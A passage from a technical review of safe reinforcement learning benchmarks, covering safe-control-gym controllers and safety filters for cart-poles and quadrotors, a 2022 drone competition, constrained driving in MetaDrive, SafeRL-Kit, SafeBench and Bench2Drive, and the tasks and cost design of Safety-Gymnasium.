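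*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a companion review by the same group, distinguishes three levels of safety. The highest guarantees that the constraint holds at every step. The middle level requires it to hold at each step with probability at least p. The lowest only encourages safety, and the review places the CMDP's limit on expected total cost there. The middle level is stricter than the CMDP even when both allow the same expected number of violations. With p = 0.975, an agent can expect at most 25 violations in 1,000 steps, and no single step may carry a risk above 2.5%. Under a CMDP cost limit of 25, the agent may cross one hazard in every episode, as long as its expected total cost stays within the limit.

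In theory, a cost limit of 0 removes most of the difference, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations practically never happen. During training, however, a Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after violations occur.

The constraint formula also gives more information than Safety Gym's cost of 0 or 1. In the cart example, a value of −0.05 means the cart is 5 centimetres from a violation.

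### The controllers

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) approximates the robot's motion near the target by linear equations. From these it computes a matrix K in advance and then applies:

u = u_ref − K(x − x_ref)

LQR minimises J when motion is linear and unconstrained. It takes little computation, but it ignores constraints and becomes less accurate as the robot moves away from the conditions around which its motion was approximated.

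At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses the equations to find the sequence of inputs that minimises J over the next several steps while respecting the constraints. It applies only the first input, then measures the new state and repeats the calculation. Linear MPC is faster because it uses the linear approximation, while nonlinear MPC uses the full equations.

GP-MPC uses data to correct the equations. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, estimates the difference between the motion the equations predict and the actual motion. The planner adds this correction and stays further from the boundary when the uncertainty is larger. If the boundary is at 1 metre and the planner needs a margin of 0.1 metres, it plans to stay within 0.9 metres.

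Brunke and colleagues showed the effect of model error on a 2D quadrotor whose model had 1.5 times the true mass and moment of inertia. Linear MPC predicted a slow response to full thrust, so the drone, which was lighter than modeled, overshot the position limit. GP-MPC stayed within the limit after fitting a correction to the model with 800 samples, or 80 seconds of data.

PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another standard learning algorithm, represent reinforcement learning without a model. Neither knows about constraints. The safe variant adds a safety layer to PPO. Before the main training, neural networks learn how a command changes each constraint one step later:

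c(x_{i+1}) ≈ c(x_i) + g(x_i)ᵀu_i

If PPO outputs a command that would push this prediction above zero, the layer replaces it with the closest command that wouldn't. The layer needs no equations, but it predicts only one step ahead. A drone flying fast towards a wall may still be safe at the next step even though it can no longer stop in time.

### Two safety filters

A safety filter also changes the learned command as little as possible, but it uses a model to protect every later step as well. In general form, it solves:

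minimise ‖u − u_learned‖² subject to the next state lying in Ω, whatever disturbance occurs within the assumed bounds

Ω is a set of states from which some controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. A state can satisfy every constraint and still lie outside Ω, as with the fast drone near the wall.

Model predictive safety certification does not require an explicit description of Ω. It searches for a plan that respects all constraints for a fixed number of steps and ends in a small region where a simple backup controller can hold the robot. The constraints include a margin for model errors. The filter applies the learned command if such a plan can start with it, and otherwise applies the nearest command that can start one. As long as the errors stay within the assumed bounds, the robot can fall back on the rest of the previous plan.

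A control barrier function B(x) defines the safe set as all states where B is zero or above. The filter then requires:

dB/dt ≥ −B(x)

Suppose a robot moves towards a wall 1 metre from its starting point, and the command u is its speed. With B = 1 − x, the condition becomes u ≤ 1 − x. Half a metre from the wall, the robot may move at up to 0.5 metres per second; at 10 centimetres, the limit is 0.1. If a learned policy outputs 0.8 at the halfway point, the filter lowers it to 0.5. A quadrotor's commands are forces, so its barrier function must also include speed, and finding a suitable function is often the difficult part. If the model is wrong, the filter computes dB/dt wrongly and can let an unsafe command through. The Toronto version therefore trains a neural network to correct the error.

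| Method | Needs equations | Treatment of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | yes | none |
| Linear and nonlinear MPC | yes | part of the plan |
| GP-MPC | yes, then corrects them | part of the plan, with a margin for uncertainty |
| PPO, SAC | no | none |
| PPO with safety layer | no | one step ahead |
| Predictive safety filter | yes | a plan that ends in a safe region |
| Barrier-function filter | yes | slows the approach to the boundary |

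### What the first experiments found

Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave GP-MPC a wrong model. They describe its parameters as "overestimated by 150%", though they may have meant 150% of the true values, as in the companion review. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC still moved almost exactly like an LQR controller with the correct parameters. The 2D quadrotor had to fly a circle of 1 metre radius. LQR tracked it rather poorly because its linear approximation becomes inaccurate in fast manoeuvres, while PPO and SAC followed it with slow oscillations.

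The methods differed most in how much data they needed. PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match GP-MPC's performance before any learning. GP-MPC then reached its best performance with a tenth of the data or less. With enough training, PPO and SAC caught up on the cart-pole, and PPO also caught up on the quadrotor.

Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the equations that GP-MPC had from the start. The experiment therefore measures how much practice a rough model can replace, which was about 1,000 seconds on these two tasks. The cart-pole has four state variables and the 2D quadrotor six, and textbook physics describes both well, so the result provides little evidence about tasks for which nobody can write a reasonable model.

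Constraint violations followed the same pattern. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC and the barrier-function filter reduced violations with far fewer training examples than PPO with a safety layer needed. After training, all three spent a similarly small fraction of time in violation. Plain PPO also reduced its violations despite having no information about constraints, but it did not match GP-MPC or the filter.

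In a harder test, the quadrotor had to follow a path that extended beyond the permitted area, so it could not track the path perfectly and stay safe. Linear MPC with the wrong model left the area. GP-MPC gave up some tracking accuracy to stay inside. Adding a safety layer to PPO reduced constraint violations, but the combination struggled to balance tracking and safety.

On the cart-pole, over ten seeds, Brunke and colleagues compared plain PPO, PPO with a penalty near the constraint boundary, and PPO with a safety layer. Each run used more than nine hours of simulated time. Both the penalty and the safety layer substantially reduced violations compared with plain PPO. The safety layer had the fewest violations and did not slow learning, but it needed careful tuning of how early it intervenes.

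To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues varied the pole's length and added random noise to the commands. LQR and GP-MPC handled a wrong pole length better than the learning agents did, though PPO improved when trained on poles of many lengths. RAP, which trains the agent against simulated opponents that disturb its commands, handled noisy commands well but a wrong pole length less well. Having a model gave no clear advantage against noise. Yuan and colleagues suspect that GP-MPC did worse because it updated its commands less often, a setting they chose to save computing time.

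The safe-control-gym paper warns that fair numerical comparisons require careful tuning, which it did not attempt in full. PPO, for instance, learned more steadily with larger batches of data, especially on the quadrotor. The baselines included neither CPO nor any Lagrangian method, so the experiments neither confirm nor contradict the 2019 Safety Gym ranking.

### Training with a filter, in simulation and on a real drone

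If a policy was trained without a safety filter, adding one can cause chattering, in which the policy repeatedly outputs unsafe commands, the filter repeatedly blocks them, and the robot jerks back and forth near the safety boundary. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) reduces chattering by minimising the corrections over several future steps instead of only the next one. On a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, this method reduced chattering by more than a factor of four compared with earlier predictive filters.

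The same three researchers then put the filter into training. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), they filtered every command PPO tried, subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and started episodes only from states that the filter could certify as safe. The simulated task, in safe-control-gym, was a 3D figure eight that the drone had to fly in five seconds. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly was unsafe. The maximum total reward was 250, and each setting had five seeds:

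| Training method | Reward, tested with filter | Reward, tested without | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| PPO, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

The filter almost eliminated violations during training, which neither the CMDP algorithms nor a fixed penalty can guarantee. A few violations remained because the researchers let the filter exceed the constraints slightly when it could find no other solution. No method violated the constraints in testing while the filter was on. The reward was only slightly higher than with the best fixed penalty, at 214.1 against 210.3, with standard deviations of about 14.

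With a correction weight of 1, the policy became dependent on the filter, and its reward collapsed to 31.2 without it. With a weight of 10, the policy earned the same average reward with or without the filter, but it still violated constraints when the filter was off. Training with the filter, the penalty and the safe starts took about five times as long per step. With these additions, PPO reached a reward of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, so training in simulation still took roughly twice as long overall. The saving in steps matters more on a real robot, where each step uses flying time.

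Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried CPO and the safety layer on their tasks, and neither converged. They suspect this was due to the number of state variables (twelve for the 3D quadrotor) and the difficulty of staying safe. This is one group's result, and tuning could also explain it, but it is one of the few direct tests of CPO against methods from control theory.

For the hardware tests, the group trained policies in a simulator that included the Crazyflie's own software, then flew each policy five times on the real drone with the filter on. Out of a maximum reward of 375, plain PPO earned 263.5, PPO with a penalty of 1 per violation earned 311.7, and the filter-trained policy with a correction weight of 1 earned 316.1. The simple penalty achieved most of the improvement in flight, but PPO with the penalty violated constraints in 14.3% of training steps, compared with 6.3% for the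 filter-trained policy.

The filter's guarantee was also weaker on the real drone, because it holds only if the model's error never exceeds the assumed bound. The researchers set the bound at 0.0515, the mean error plus three standard deviations, because the measurements contained many outliers. The largest measured error was 0.1267, so some errors were larger than the filter was designed to handle.

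### The 2022 competition

The Toronto group and its partners used the suite for a competition at IROS 2022, a large robotics conference. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the task, which was to fly a Crazyflie drone through a series of gates in order, avoid obstacles and stop at a target. The controller received a gate's exact position only within half a metre of it. The four simulated levels progressively added unknown mass, shifted gates and obstacles, and new conditions in every episode. In the last stage, the teams' controllers ran on a real drone in Toronto, so teams could compete from anywhere.

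To check the simulation, the organisers flew seven test controllers 30 times each. Real and simulated paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average.

At each stage the three best teams received 20, 10 and 5 points for safe, fast flight, and the same again for efficiency, which counted flight time plus the time spent learning. Any collision or constraint violation made a run a failure. Adding up the two kinds of points separately gives:

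| Team | Safe, fast flight | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H² (Singapore) | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Ekumen (Argentina) | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | 60 | 25 | 85 |

H² won because of its efficiency. It had the fewest flight points of the three, although it came first on the real drone. It joined the gates with smooth polynomial curves and replanned whenever a gate's true position became known. The Chinese team also planned a path, and trained a neural network on 16 flights to estimate the error in the drone's mass.

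Ekumen used a form of model predictive control that balances speed against accuracy along a path. In 100 simulated runs at the hardest level, 2% had collisions and 4% had constraint violations, with flight times between 10 and 11.5 seconds. The real drone took about 21 seconds. The simulator had paused during each calculation, but the real drone kept flying. The organisers concluded that future editions should cap computing time in simulation.

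None of the top three in the competition relied on reinforcement learning. One participant thought it less plausible for this task than traditional control, and another noted that the scoring penalised time spent learning. In the organisers' survey, participants rated the competition's relevance to learning at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for robotics. Planning and control were enough for a small course with known physics. Because half the points went to efficiency, the competition was a poor test of what a fully trained learning agent could do.

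### Later papers and the question of equal treatment

Researchers have continued to use the suite for methods from both reinforcement learning and control theory. *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) used it to tune a conventional PID controller on the 2D quadrotor. Two papers from 2026 tested safe reinforcement learning on the cart-pole. *Fuz-RL* (2026) required the pole to stay within 0.2 radians of vertical, about 11 degrees. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) required the cart to stay within 0.2 metres of the centre and did not constrain the pole's angle, so the two papers' violation rates are not comparable.

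*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examined how unequal treatment affects comparisons between reinforcement learning and conventional control, using a quadrotor with a fixed arm that is not part of safe-control-gym. It found that earlier studies often favoured reinforcement learning by giving the learning agent the exact objective, representative data for tuning and information about the future path, while the conventional controller lacked some of these. When both had all three, the conventional controller had lower steady-state error and did better in slower tasks. Reinforcement learning responded better to rapid changes and performed better in tasks that demanded agility.

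In the Toronto experiments, GP-MPC had more information than PPO and SAC. It had equations for the system's dynamics and could plan along the future path, while PPO and SAC had no equations and received only the current target position. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026), which cites the suite, studies several of these choices in simulation.

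Faster simulation makes equal tuning more practical. *Crazyflow* (2026), which presents a drone simulator that runs on graphics processors, argues that algorithms can be compared fairly only after thorough tuning, and that the simulator trains agents quickly enough to allow it. A drone-racing class at the Technical University of Munich, modelled on the 2022 competition, now uses the simulator, and its students move their controllers from simulation to real drones within one term.

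## Driving benchmarks with safety costs, 2021 to 2026

A car in traffic should never crash, but researchers who apply constrained reinforcement learning to driving tend to count harm as Safety Gym does, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a limit on the total. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the simulator that these researchers use in several of their comparisons.

### Turning driving into a constrained task

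In MetaDrive, the agent controls a car's steering, acceleration and braking. At each step it receives 240 lidar readings, each giving the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 metres away. It also receives the car's speed, heading, steering angle and distance from the edges of the road, and the relative positions of checkpoints along the route.

The reward at each step is:

R = R_disp + 0.1·R_speed + R_term

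R_disp is the distance the car has advanced along its lane since the last step, and R_speed is the car's speed divided by 80 km/h. R_term applies only at the last step of an episode, where it replaces the other two terms. It is +10 if the car has reached its destination and −5 if it has crashed or left the road.

The simulator counts cost separately, adding 1 for every step in which the car is colliding with a vehicle, an obstacle, a sidewalk or a building.

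In MetaDrive's ordinary driving tasks, a crash ends the episode. In its safe-driving tasks, the car carries on after hitting an obstacle or another vehicle, and the cost keeps accumulating. This choice determines how much cost there is to count. Suppose an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and every collision lasts one step:

| Chance of a collision at each step | Average cost if the car carries on | Average cost if a crash ends the episode |
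|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.00 |

If a crash ends the episode, the episode's cost is 0 or 1, and the average cost is the probability of crashing. A car that is twice as likely to crash at each step then scores almost the same, and no policy can exceed a cost limit of 1 or more. Dividing the cost by the number of steps driven reveals the difference, because the more dangerous car has shorter episodes, about 100 steps on average against 200.

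Ending the episode also acts as a hidden penalty, because the car loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. A crash near the start therefore loses more reward than the same crash near the destination. *SafeRL-Kit*, a driving toolkit from 2022, reports that agents could not learn to drive when episodes ended at the first unsafe step, so the rule was dropped.

Letting the car continue after a collision also distorts the cost, because a car stuck against an obstacle for 30 steps incurs the same cost as one that has 30 brief collisions.

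### MetaDrive's roads and first results

MetaDrive builds its roads from blocks such as straights, curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections. The generator picks a block type at random, draws its length, curvature and number of lanes, and rotates it to fit an open end of the existing network. If the new block overlaps the old ones, the generator tries another, and after too many failures it removes the previous block and continues. MetaDrive then adds vehicles that follow fixed driving rules and react to the agent. The safe-driving tasks also include cones, warning triangles and broken-down cars.

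Li and colleagues gave up realistic images for speed. One copy of their simulator runs at about 300 steps per second on an ordinary PC. The 2021 version had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

Their main safe-driving experiment compared five agents. Two use a fixed penalty on cost. The other three are CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and SAC, with a PID controller setting the multiplier for SAC. All five trained for 500,000 steps, and the constrained agents had a cost limit of 1 per episode. The test results were:

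| Agent | Reward | Cost | Episodes that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 327.1 | 3.38 | 80.1% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 197.3 | 3.33 | 20.7% |
| SAC-Lag | 324.2 | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| PPO-Lag | 269.5 | 1.82 | 47.7% |
| CPO | 194.1 | 1.71 | 21.0% |

The Lagrangian methods cut cost by almost half compared with the fixed penalty. SAC's success rate fell by nine percentage points, while PPO's rose. But all three constrained agents exceeded the cost limit of 1 by at least 70% in the test. Li and colleagues write that SAC-Lag satisfies the constraint, which may be true in training but doesn't match these test results. They tried only one penalty weight, so a different fixed penalty might have done as well.

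CPO has the lowest cost, but this is poor evidence of a reversal of the 2019 Safety Gym result, where CPO exceeded the limit by far more than the Lagrangian methods did. CPO's results varied widely between training runs, with a mean success rate of 21% and a standard deviation of 29 points, and a mean cost of 1.71 with a standard deviation of 1.02. A car that doesn't get far also has fewer chances to hit anything. Since reward mostly measures distance, cost per 100 units of reward is a rough measure of risk per distance. On this measure CPO is the worst of the three constrained agents, at 0.88, compared with 0.59 for SAC-Lag and 0.68 for PPO-Lag. The figures for SAC and PPO with a penalty are 1.03 and 1.69.

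The short training also favours SAC, which reuses old experience, over PPO and CPO, which discard each batch after use. In Safety Gym, PPO and CPO trained for at least 10 million steps, twenty times as long.

### More training maps, lower test cost

Because the generator can produce any number of maps, Li and colleagues could use separate maps for training and testing. They trained PPO-Lag, this time with a cost limit of 3, and PPO with a fixed penalty on map sets of different sizes. With few training maps, both agents had a low cost in training but a high cost in testing. The test cost fell as the number of training maps grew. Li and colleagues plot these results but state only one number, that PPO-Lag had about 50% less test cost than PPO with the fixed penalty.

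The Lagrange multiplier can't correct for this, because it responds only to cost measured in training. If the agent has learned to avoid collisions on five training roads, the multiplier stops rising, even if the agent would drive badly on a sixth. The cost limit therefore applies only to the training maps.

Variety within the maps also mattered. An agent trained on 100 maps of three blocks each did better on new three-block maps than an agent trained on 300 single blocks, although both had mastered their own training roads. In another test, one agent trained with about 10 other vehicles and a second with 0 to 40. The first failed completely in dense traffic, while the second performed fairly well even at densities higher than any in its training. Both tests measured ordinary driving performance, without a cost limit.

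### SafeRL-Kit and the demand for zero cost

The designers of SafeRL-Kit objected to non-zero cost limits in driving, where any unsafe act can be a catastrophe. They set the aim at zero cost. Their algorithms constrain the future cost expected from the current state instead of the total for the episode:

Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ

Q_c is the expected discounted cost from now on if the agent takes action a in state s. The limit on Q_c, δ, is 0.1 for most algorithms, and the discount factor is 0.99. A collision certain to happen 100 steps ahead counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is over the limit, so the agent already has to change course. A collision 230 steps ahead counts as just under 0.1, which is within the limit, so the agent doesn't have to react yet.

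The toolkit contains five algorithms, all of which reuse stored experience and share the same base algorithm, TD3:

- Safety Layer corrects unsafe commands one step ahead, as in safe-control-gym.
- Recovery RL trains a second policy that only reduces risk, and hands control to it when the predicted risk of the first policy's command is too high.
- The off-policy Lagrangian method puts a single price on expected future cost.
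- Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) uses a neural network to set a separate price for each state.
- Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO), the designers' own method, uses the same kind of penalty as P3O, with a fixed price of 5.

They tested these on two tasks. In SpeedLimit, a simulated race car earns reward for driving forward and incurs cost whenever it exceeds 1.5 metres per second. The other task is MetaDrive with twice the original traffic density, where leaving the road also adds cost. The results are averages over five seeds:

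| Algorithm | SpeedLimit reward | SpeedLimit cost | MetaDrive success | MetaDrive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | 651.6 | 76.3 | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | 623.7 | 187.1 | 78% | 14.2 |
| Lagrangian | 565.5 | 7.3 | 74% | 9.2 |
| FAC | 631.6 | 7.8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| EPO | 684.9 | 5.4 | 73% | 4.3 |

EPO, FAC and the Lagrangian method, which build the constraint into training, all beat Safety Layer and Recovery RL, which correct or replace commands afterwards. *SafeRL-Kit* attributes Safety Layer's weakness to predicting cost linearly and looking only one step ahead, and Recovery RL's to errors in estimating risk. The Lagrangian methods were sensitive to how fast the multiplier changes, FAC most of all.

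None of the five reached the target of zero cost in MetaDrive. All of them would have met Safety Gym's limit of 25, so whether they count as successes depends on the limit used.

The experiment also does not cleanly compare constraints with penalties. In this version of MetaDrive, the reward penalised collisions and leaving the road because the task was otherwise too hard for the agents to learn. Every algorithm, including the unconstrained baseline, therefore received a reward penalty, and the constrained ones also had a limit.

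### The same group's comparison on six tasks

Later in 2022, the toolkit's designers extended the comparison in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), replacing EPO with a new method, the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL). USL first trains a policy with EPO's penalty. Whenever that policy outputs a command whose expected future cost exceeds the limit, USL adjusts the command in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the predicted cost fastest. It stops when the prediction meets the limit or after 20 steps, which are enough to bring a full command down to zero. With these adjustments, each decision took about five times as long, but the controller still made 400 decisions per second.

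The six tasks were a speed limit for a four-legged robot, the cart-pole and the quadrotor from safe-control-gym, a Goal task with Safety Gym's Point robot, a robot arm that pushes a cube past an obstacle, and MetaDrive. The table gives the percentage of steps with a cost in the trained policies on five of them, with TD3 as the unconstrained baseline:

| Task | USL | FAC | Lagrangian | Recovery RL | Safety Layer | TD3 |
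|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.63 | 1.07 | 27.17 | 15.10 | 12.73 | 95.34 |
| Cart-pole | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 6.98 | 12.89 |
| Quadrotor | 0.17 | 6.33 | 5.77 | 6.22 | 18.79 | 48.40 |
| Robot arm | 0.17 | 3.48 | 6.28 | 0.66 | 6.28 | 12.56 |
| MetaDrive | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.85 | 2.83 | 2.59 | 3.81 |

On the Safety Gym task, Safety Layer incurred a cost in 5.17% of steps, barely below TD3's 5.41%. The rate was 2.47% for the Lagrangian method and 1.84% for FAC.

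USL, the method proposed in the paper, has the lowest cost rate on four of the tasks in the table, usually with competitive reward. FAC has a slightly lower cost rate on MetaDrive, but its success rate is 69%, against 73% for USL. The order of the other methods changes with the task. Recovery RL comes second on the robot arm and last among the safe methods on MetaDrive. The Lagrangian method had far less cost than Safety Layer when a race car had to keep to a speed limit, but about twice as much with a four-legged robot. Its average cost rate with that robot was 27.17%, with a confidence interval of 14 points either way, so some runs must have had much higher cost rates.

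The two papers effectively report the same driving experiment. Dividing the MetaDrive costs in *SafeRL-Kit* by 500 gives the percentages in the later paper to within about a hundredth of a point for all four algorithms that appear in both, and the confidence intervals also match. USL's figure is the same as EPO's, which suggests either that the adjustment steps made no difference in driving or that EPO's result was carried over into the later paper. The two papers therefore don't provide independent confirmation of the MetaDrive ranking.

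Zhang and colleagues also ran CPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag on the cart-pole with a cost limit of 0. All three failed to improve and ended with a cost above zero, while USL reached zero cost with a reasonable policy. This supports constraining future cost in every state when the aim is zero violations. The result comes from one simple task, though, and Zhang and colleagues ran no such test on driving.

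### SafeBench: roads that search for a crash

Ordinary simulated traffic rarely produces dangerous situations. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that a safety-critical situation arises about once in 30,000 miles of real driving. The SafeBench platform deliberately generates such situations in CARLA, a simulator with realistic images. It starts from eight types of situation that the US road safety agency identified as common before crashes, including an obstacle in the road, a driver running a red light and a left turn across oncoming traffic. Each type has ten routes that differ in lanes, signs and surroundings.

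Four algorithms then look for versions of each situation that make the tested car fail:

| Generator | What it changes | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | starting positions of other road users | reinforcement learning |
| AdvSim | the whole paths of other vehicles | Bayesian optimisation |
| CARLA Scenario Generator | the settings of rule-based situations | a grid of possible values |
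| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | paths that must satisfy explicit constraints | particle swarm optimisation |

Learning-to-Collide and AdvSim can generate traffic that breaks road rules or physical laws. A crash in such traffic is weak evidence about the driving agent, because perhaps no driver could have avoided it. The other two generators include rules to prevent this.

Xu and colleagues tested four reinforcement learning agents, with inputs ranging from a short list of numbers to camera images, on the resulting 2,352 situations. The agents found the generated situations harder than ordinary ones. There was also a trade-off between performance in the two, so an agent's performance in ordinary traffic was a poor guide to its performance in dangerous traffic. Some situations that made one agent fail also made others fail, and the generators varied in effectiveness even on the same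 type of situation.

A gap of this kind is evidence of weaknesses, but it is not a crash rate. The generators select for situations that cause failures, so the share of crashes depends on how extensively they search and which agent they search against.

SafeBench includes safety in its evaluation score, which combines ten measures in three groups: safety (collisions, red lights, stop signs and distance driven off the road), function (such as completing the route) and manners (such as smooth acceleration). It rescales each measure to between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), then takes a weighted sum. A car can therefore make up for collisions by driving more smoothly, which a cost limit would not allow, so the separate collision rate is more informative about safety than the overall score.

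### Faster simulators, from 2023

Later simulators addressed two limits of this work, its small amounts of data and its invented traffic. *Waymax* (2023) presents a simulator that runs on specialised hardware and sets up its scenes from more than 250 hours of real city driving recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. In *GPUDrive*, Kazemkhani and colleagues (2024) report over a million simulation steps per second on graphics processors. They argue that learning to plan among many road users takes billions of steps. At MetaDrive's 300 steps per second, one copy of the simulator would need about 39 days to run a billion steps, compared with 17 minutes at a million steps per second. On Waymo's recordings, training agents to reach their goals took minutes, and training on thousands of scenes took hours. *V-Max* (2025) adds the reinforcement learning tools that Waymax lacked and lets it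 use recordings from other sources.

A driving simulator can be fast without treating collisions as a constraint. GPUDrive's users define the observations, the reward and the vehicles' motion, so safety enters through the reward unless they also track cost separately. The same is true of Waymax and V-Max, because the simulator can report a collision but the experimenter decides how it affects the agent. *CaRL* (2025) trains driving policies at large scale and also handles safety through the reward, which it aims to keep simple.

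Recorded traffic also has disadvantages for measuring safety. Li and colleagues found that agents trained on MetaDrive's generated roads did surprisingly well on real scenes from another recorded collection, Argoverse. They suspect that the real scenes were easier because the people who recorded them were driving carefully. Replayed cars also follow their recorded paths and can't brake for the agent. If the agent slows down where the original driver did not, the car behind may run into it, and a cost function that counts every collision penalizes the agent.

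### Bench2Drive: safety as a score

Bench2Drive, which Jia and colleagues released in 2024, also runs on CARLA and became a common test for systems that drive from camera images. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes the test as 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one safety-critical situation. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and a route counts as a success only if that score is 100%. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes smoothness and speed relative to nearby traffic as secondary measures.

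Safety is again an evaluation score, because the infraction penalties apply to the finished system and do not constrain its training. The success rate is still stricter than an average cost limit, since one infraction fails a route, just as one unsafe step would violate a cost limit of 0 for every episode. Like ending an episode at a crash, however, the success rate does not distinguish a car with one infraction from a car with ten, whereas the driving score can.

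Short routes make the success rate more informative. *AdaWM* (2025) describes them as more suitable for reinforcement learning than the routes in an earlier CARLA test, which run for 7 to 10 kilometres. A car that drives 150 metres without error nine times out of ten would complete 7.5 kilometres without error only about once in 200 attempts. Most systems would fail on the long routes, so the success rate would do little to distinguish them.

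Two things limit what a Bench2Drive score shows about a training method. The systems have already seen the test towns in training, and MetaDrive's results on few maps give reason to expect more infractions in unfamiliar towns. Scores also depend heavily on the quality of the training data. Many of the systems learn by imitating an expert driving program, and *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* reports twice the success rate of the next best method and credits this partly to a better expert. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) criticizes Bench2Drive's scoring, describing pitfalls in the evaluation protocol.

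### Constrained driving in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still treats driving as a constrained problem. *Brain-SAD* (2026) divides methods into soft ones, which limit cumulative cost, and hard ones, which keep every action inside a safe set. It finds that soft methods need many samples and says that hard methods, especially those that correct unsafe commands, guarantee safety at every step. In SafeRL-Kit's results, however, Safety Layer, which corrects commands in this way, still had a cost of 12.9 per episode in MetaDrive, because the correction depends on accurately predicting which commands are unsafe.

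*DRIVE* (2025) infers driving constraints from recorded human driving and compares CPO with three other planners at two locations in Germany's inD traffic data. CPO had the highest mean success rate at both, 89.2% and 90.1%, but was only 1.4 and 2.3 percentage points ahead of the next method. These success rates concern changes in speed and acceleration, so they are weak evidence of whether CPO can keep collisions under a limit.

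*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* tests whether a model that matches images with text can warn a driving agent of danger. The method uses the model's scores to adjust the agent's reward. On a hard MetaDrive setting it lowered the rate of catastrophic outcomes by 12.2 percentage points, but on an easy one it raised the rate. The two settings differ in both traffic density and map size, so the results don't show which of them matters. The test scenes also came from the same pool as the training scenes, so performance on new roads remains unknown.

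On a racing task in the same study, none of the image scores rose before a collision, so they gave no warning. No agent solved the route, and cost depended mostly on the distance travelled. An agent could therefore lower its cost by covering less of the track.

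## Safety-Gymnasium: tasks, costs and first results, 2023

Ji and colleagues at Peking University presented Safety-Gymnasium at NeurIPS 2023. It uses MuJoCo's own Python interface instead of mujoco-py, and its API follows Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym. Users can install it with one command. At every step, the environment returns the cost separately from the reward.

Ji and colleagues also repaired some faults in Safety Gym. One type of lidar could not detect low objects, and the Point and Car robots oscillated too much when they moved, so the group changed the physical parameters of both. The 2019 results for PointGoal1 therefore came from a slightly different robot on an older physics engine, so they aren't directly comparable with Safety-Gymnasium results for the task of the same name.

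### Robots and tasks

The suite adds two robots, Racecar and Ant, to the existing Point, Car and Doggo. Racecar steers like a real car, with one motor setting the speed of the rear wheels and another setting the angle of the front wheels, up to 45 degrees either way. It cannot turn on the spot as Car does by driving its two wheels in opposite directions. Ant has four legs with two controls each, eight in all, compared with twelve for Doggo.

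All five robots can do the navigation tasks, which are Goal, Button and Push from Safety Gym and a new one called Circle. Circle resembles the task in the 2017 CPO paper in which a robot ran around a circle wider than its safe zone. With the robot at position (x, y), velocity v and a circle of radius d, the reward and the level 1 cost are:

reward = v·(−y, x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − d|)

cost = 1 if |x| > x_lim, otherwise 0

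In the Circle task, the reward increases with the robot's speed around the centre and decreases as it strays from the circle. Two visible but non-solid walls at ±x_lim cut off the sides of the circle, so the best safe route runs straight along each wall. Level 2 adds walls on the other two sides.

The velocity tasks use six standard MuJoCo robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer and Walker2d. Each robot earns more reward for moving faster but incurs a cost of 1 at every step above a speed threshold. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation page, the threshold is half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps. For Swimmer, only forward speed counts, because it moves by swinging from side to side.

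Ji and colleagues describe one more task, Run, in which a robot starts in a random direction and has to cross to the other side of the map. They published no results for it and do not include it in their list of supported environments.

### How the cost adds up

Ji and colleagues object to Safety Gym's practice of reducing each step's cost to 0 or 1. It treats a robot that nudges a vase like one that sends it flying, and a robot that breaks two rules at once like one that breaks a single rule. The documentation of Safety-Gymnasium therefore gives several elements a graded cost:

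| Element | Tasks where it counts | Cost in the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Goal, Button, Push | a weight times the depth inside the hazard |
| Vase | Goal, level 2 | a fixed amount for contact, plus an amount proportional to the vase's speed if it moves fast enough |
| Pillar | Push, level 2 | a fixed amount for contact |
| Wrong button | Button | a fixed amount for touching it |
| Circle wall | Circle | 1 for crossing it outwards |
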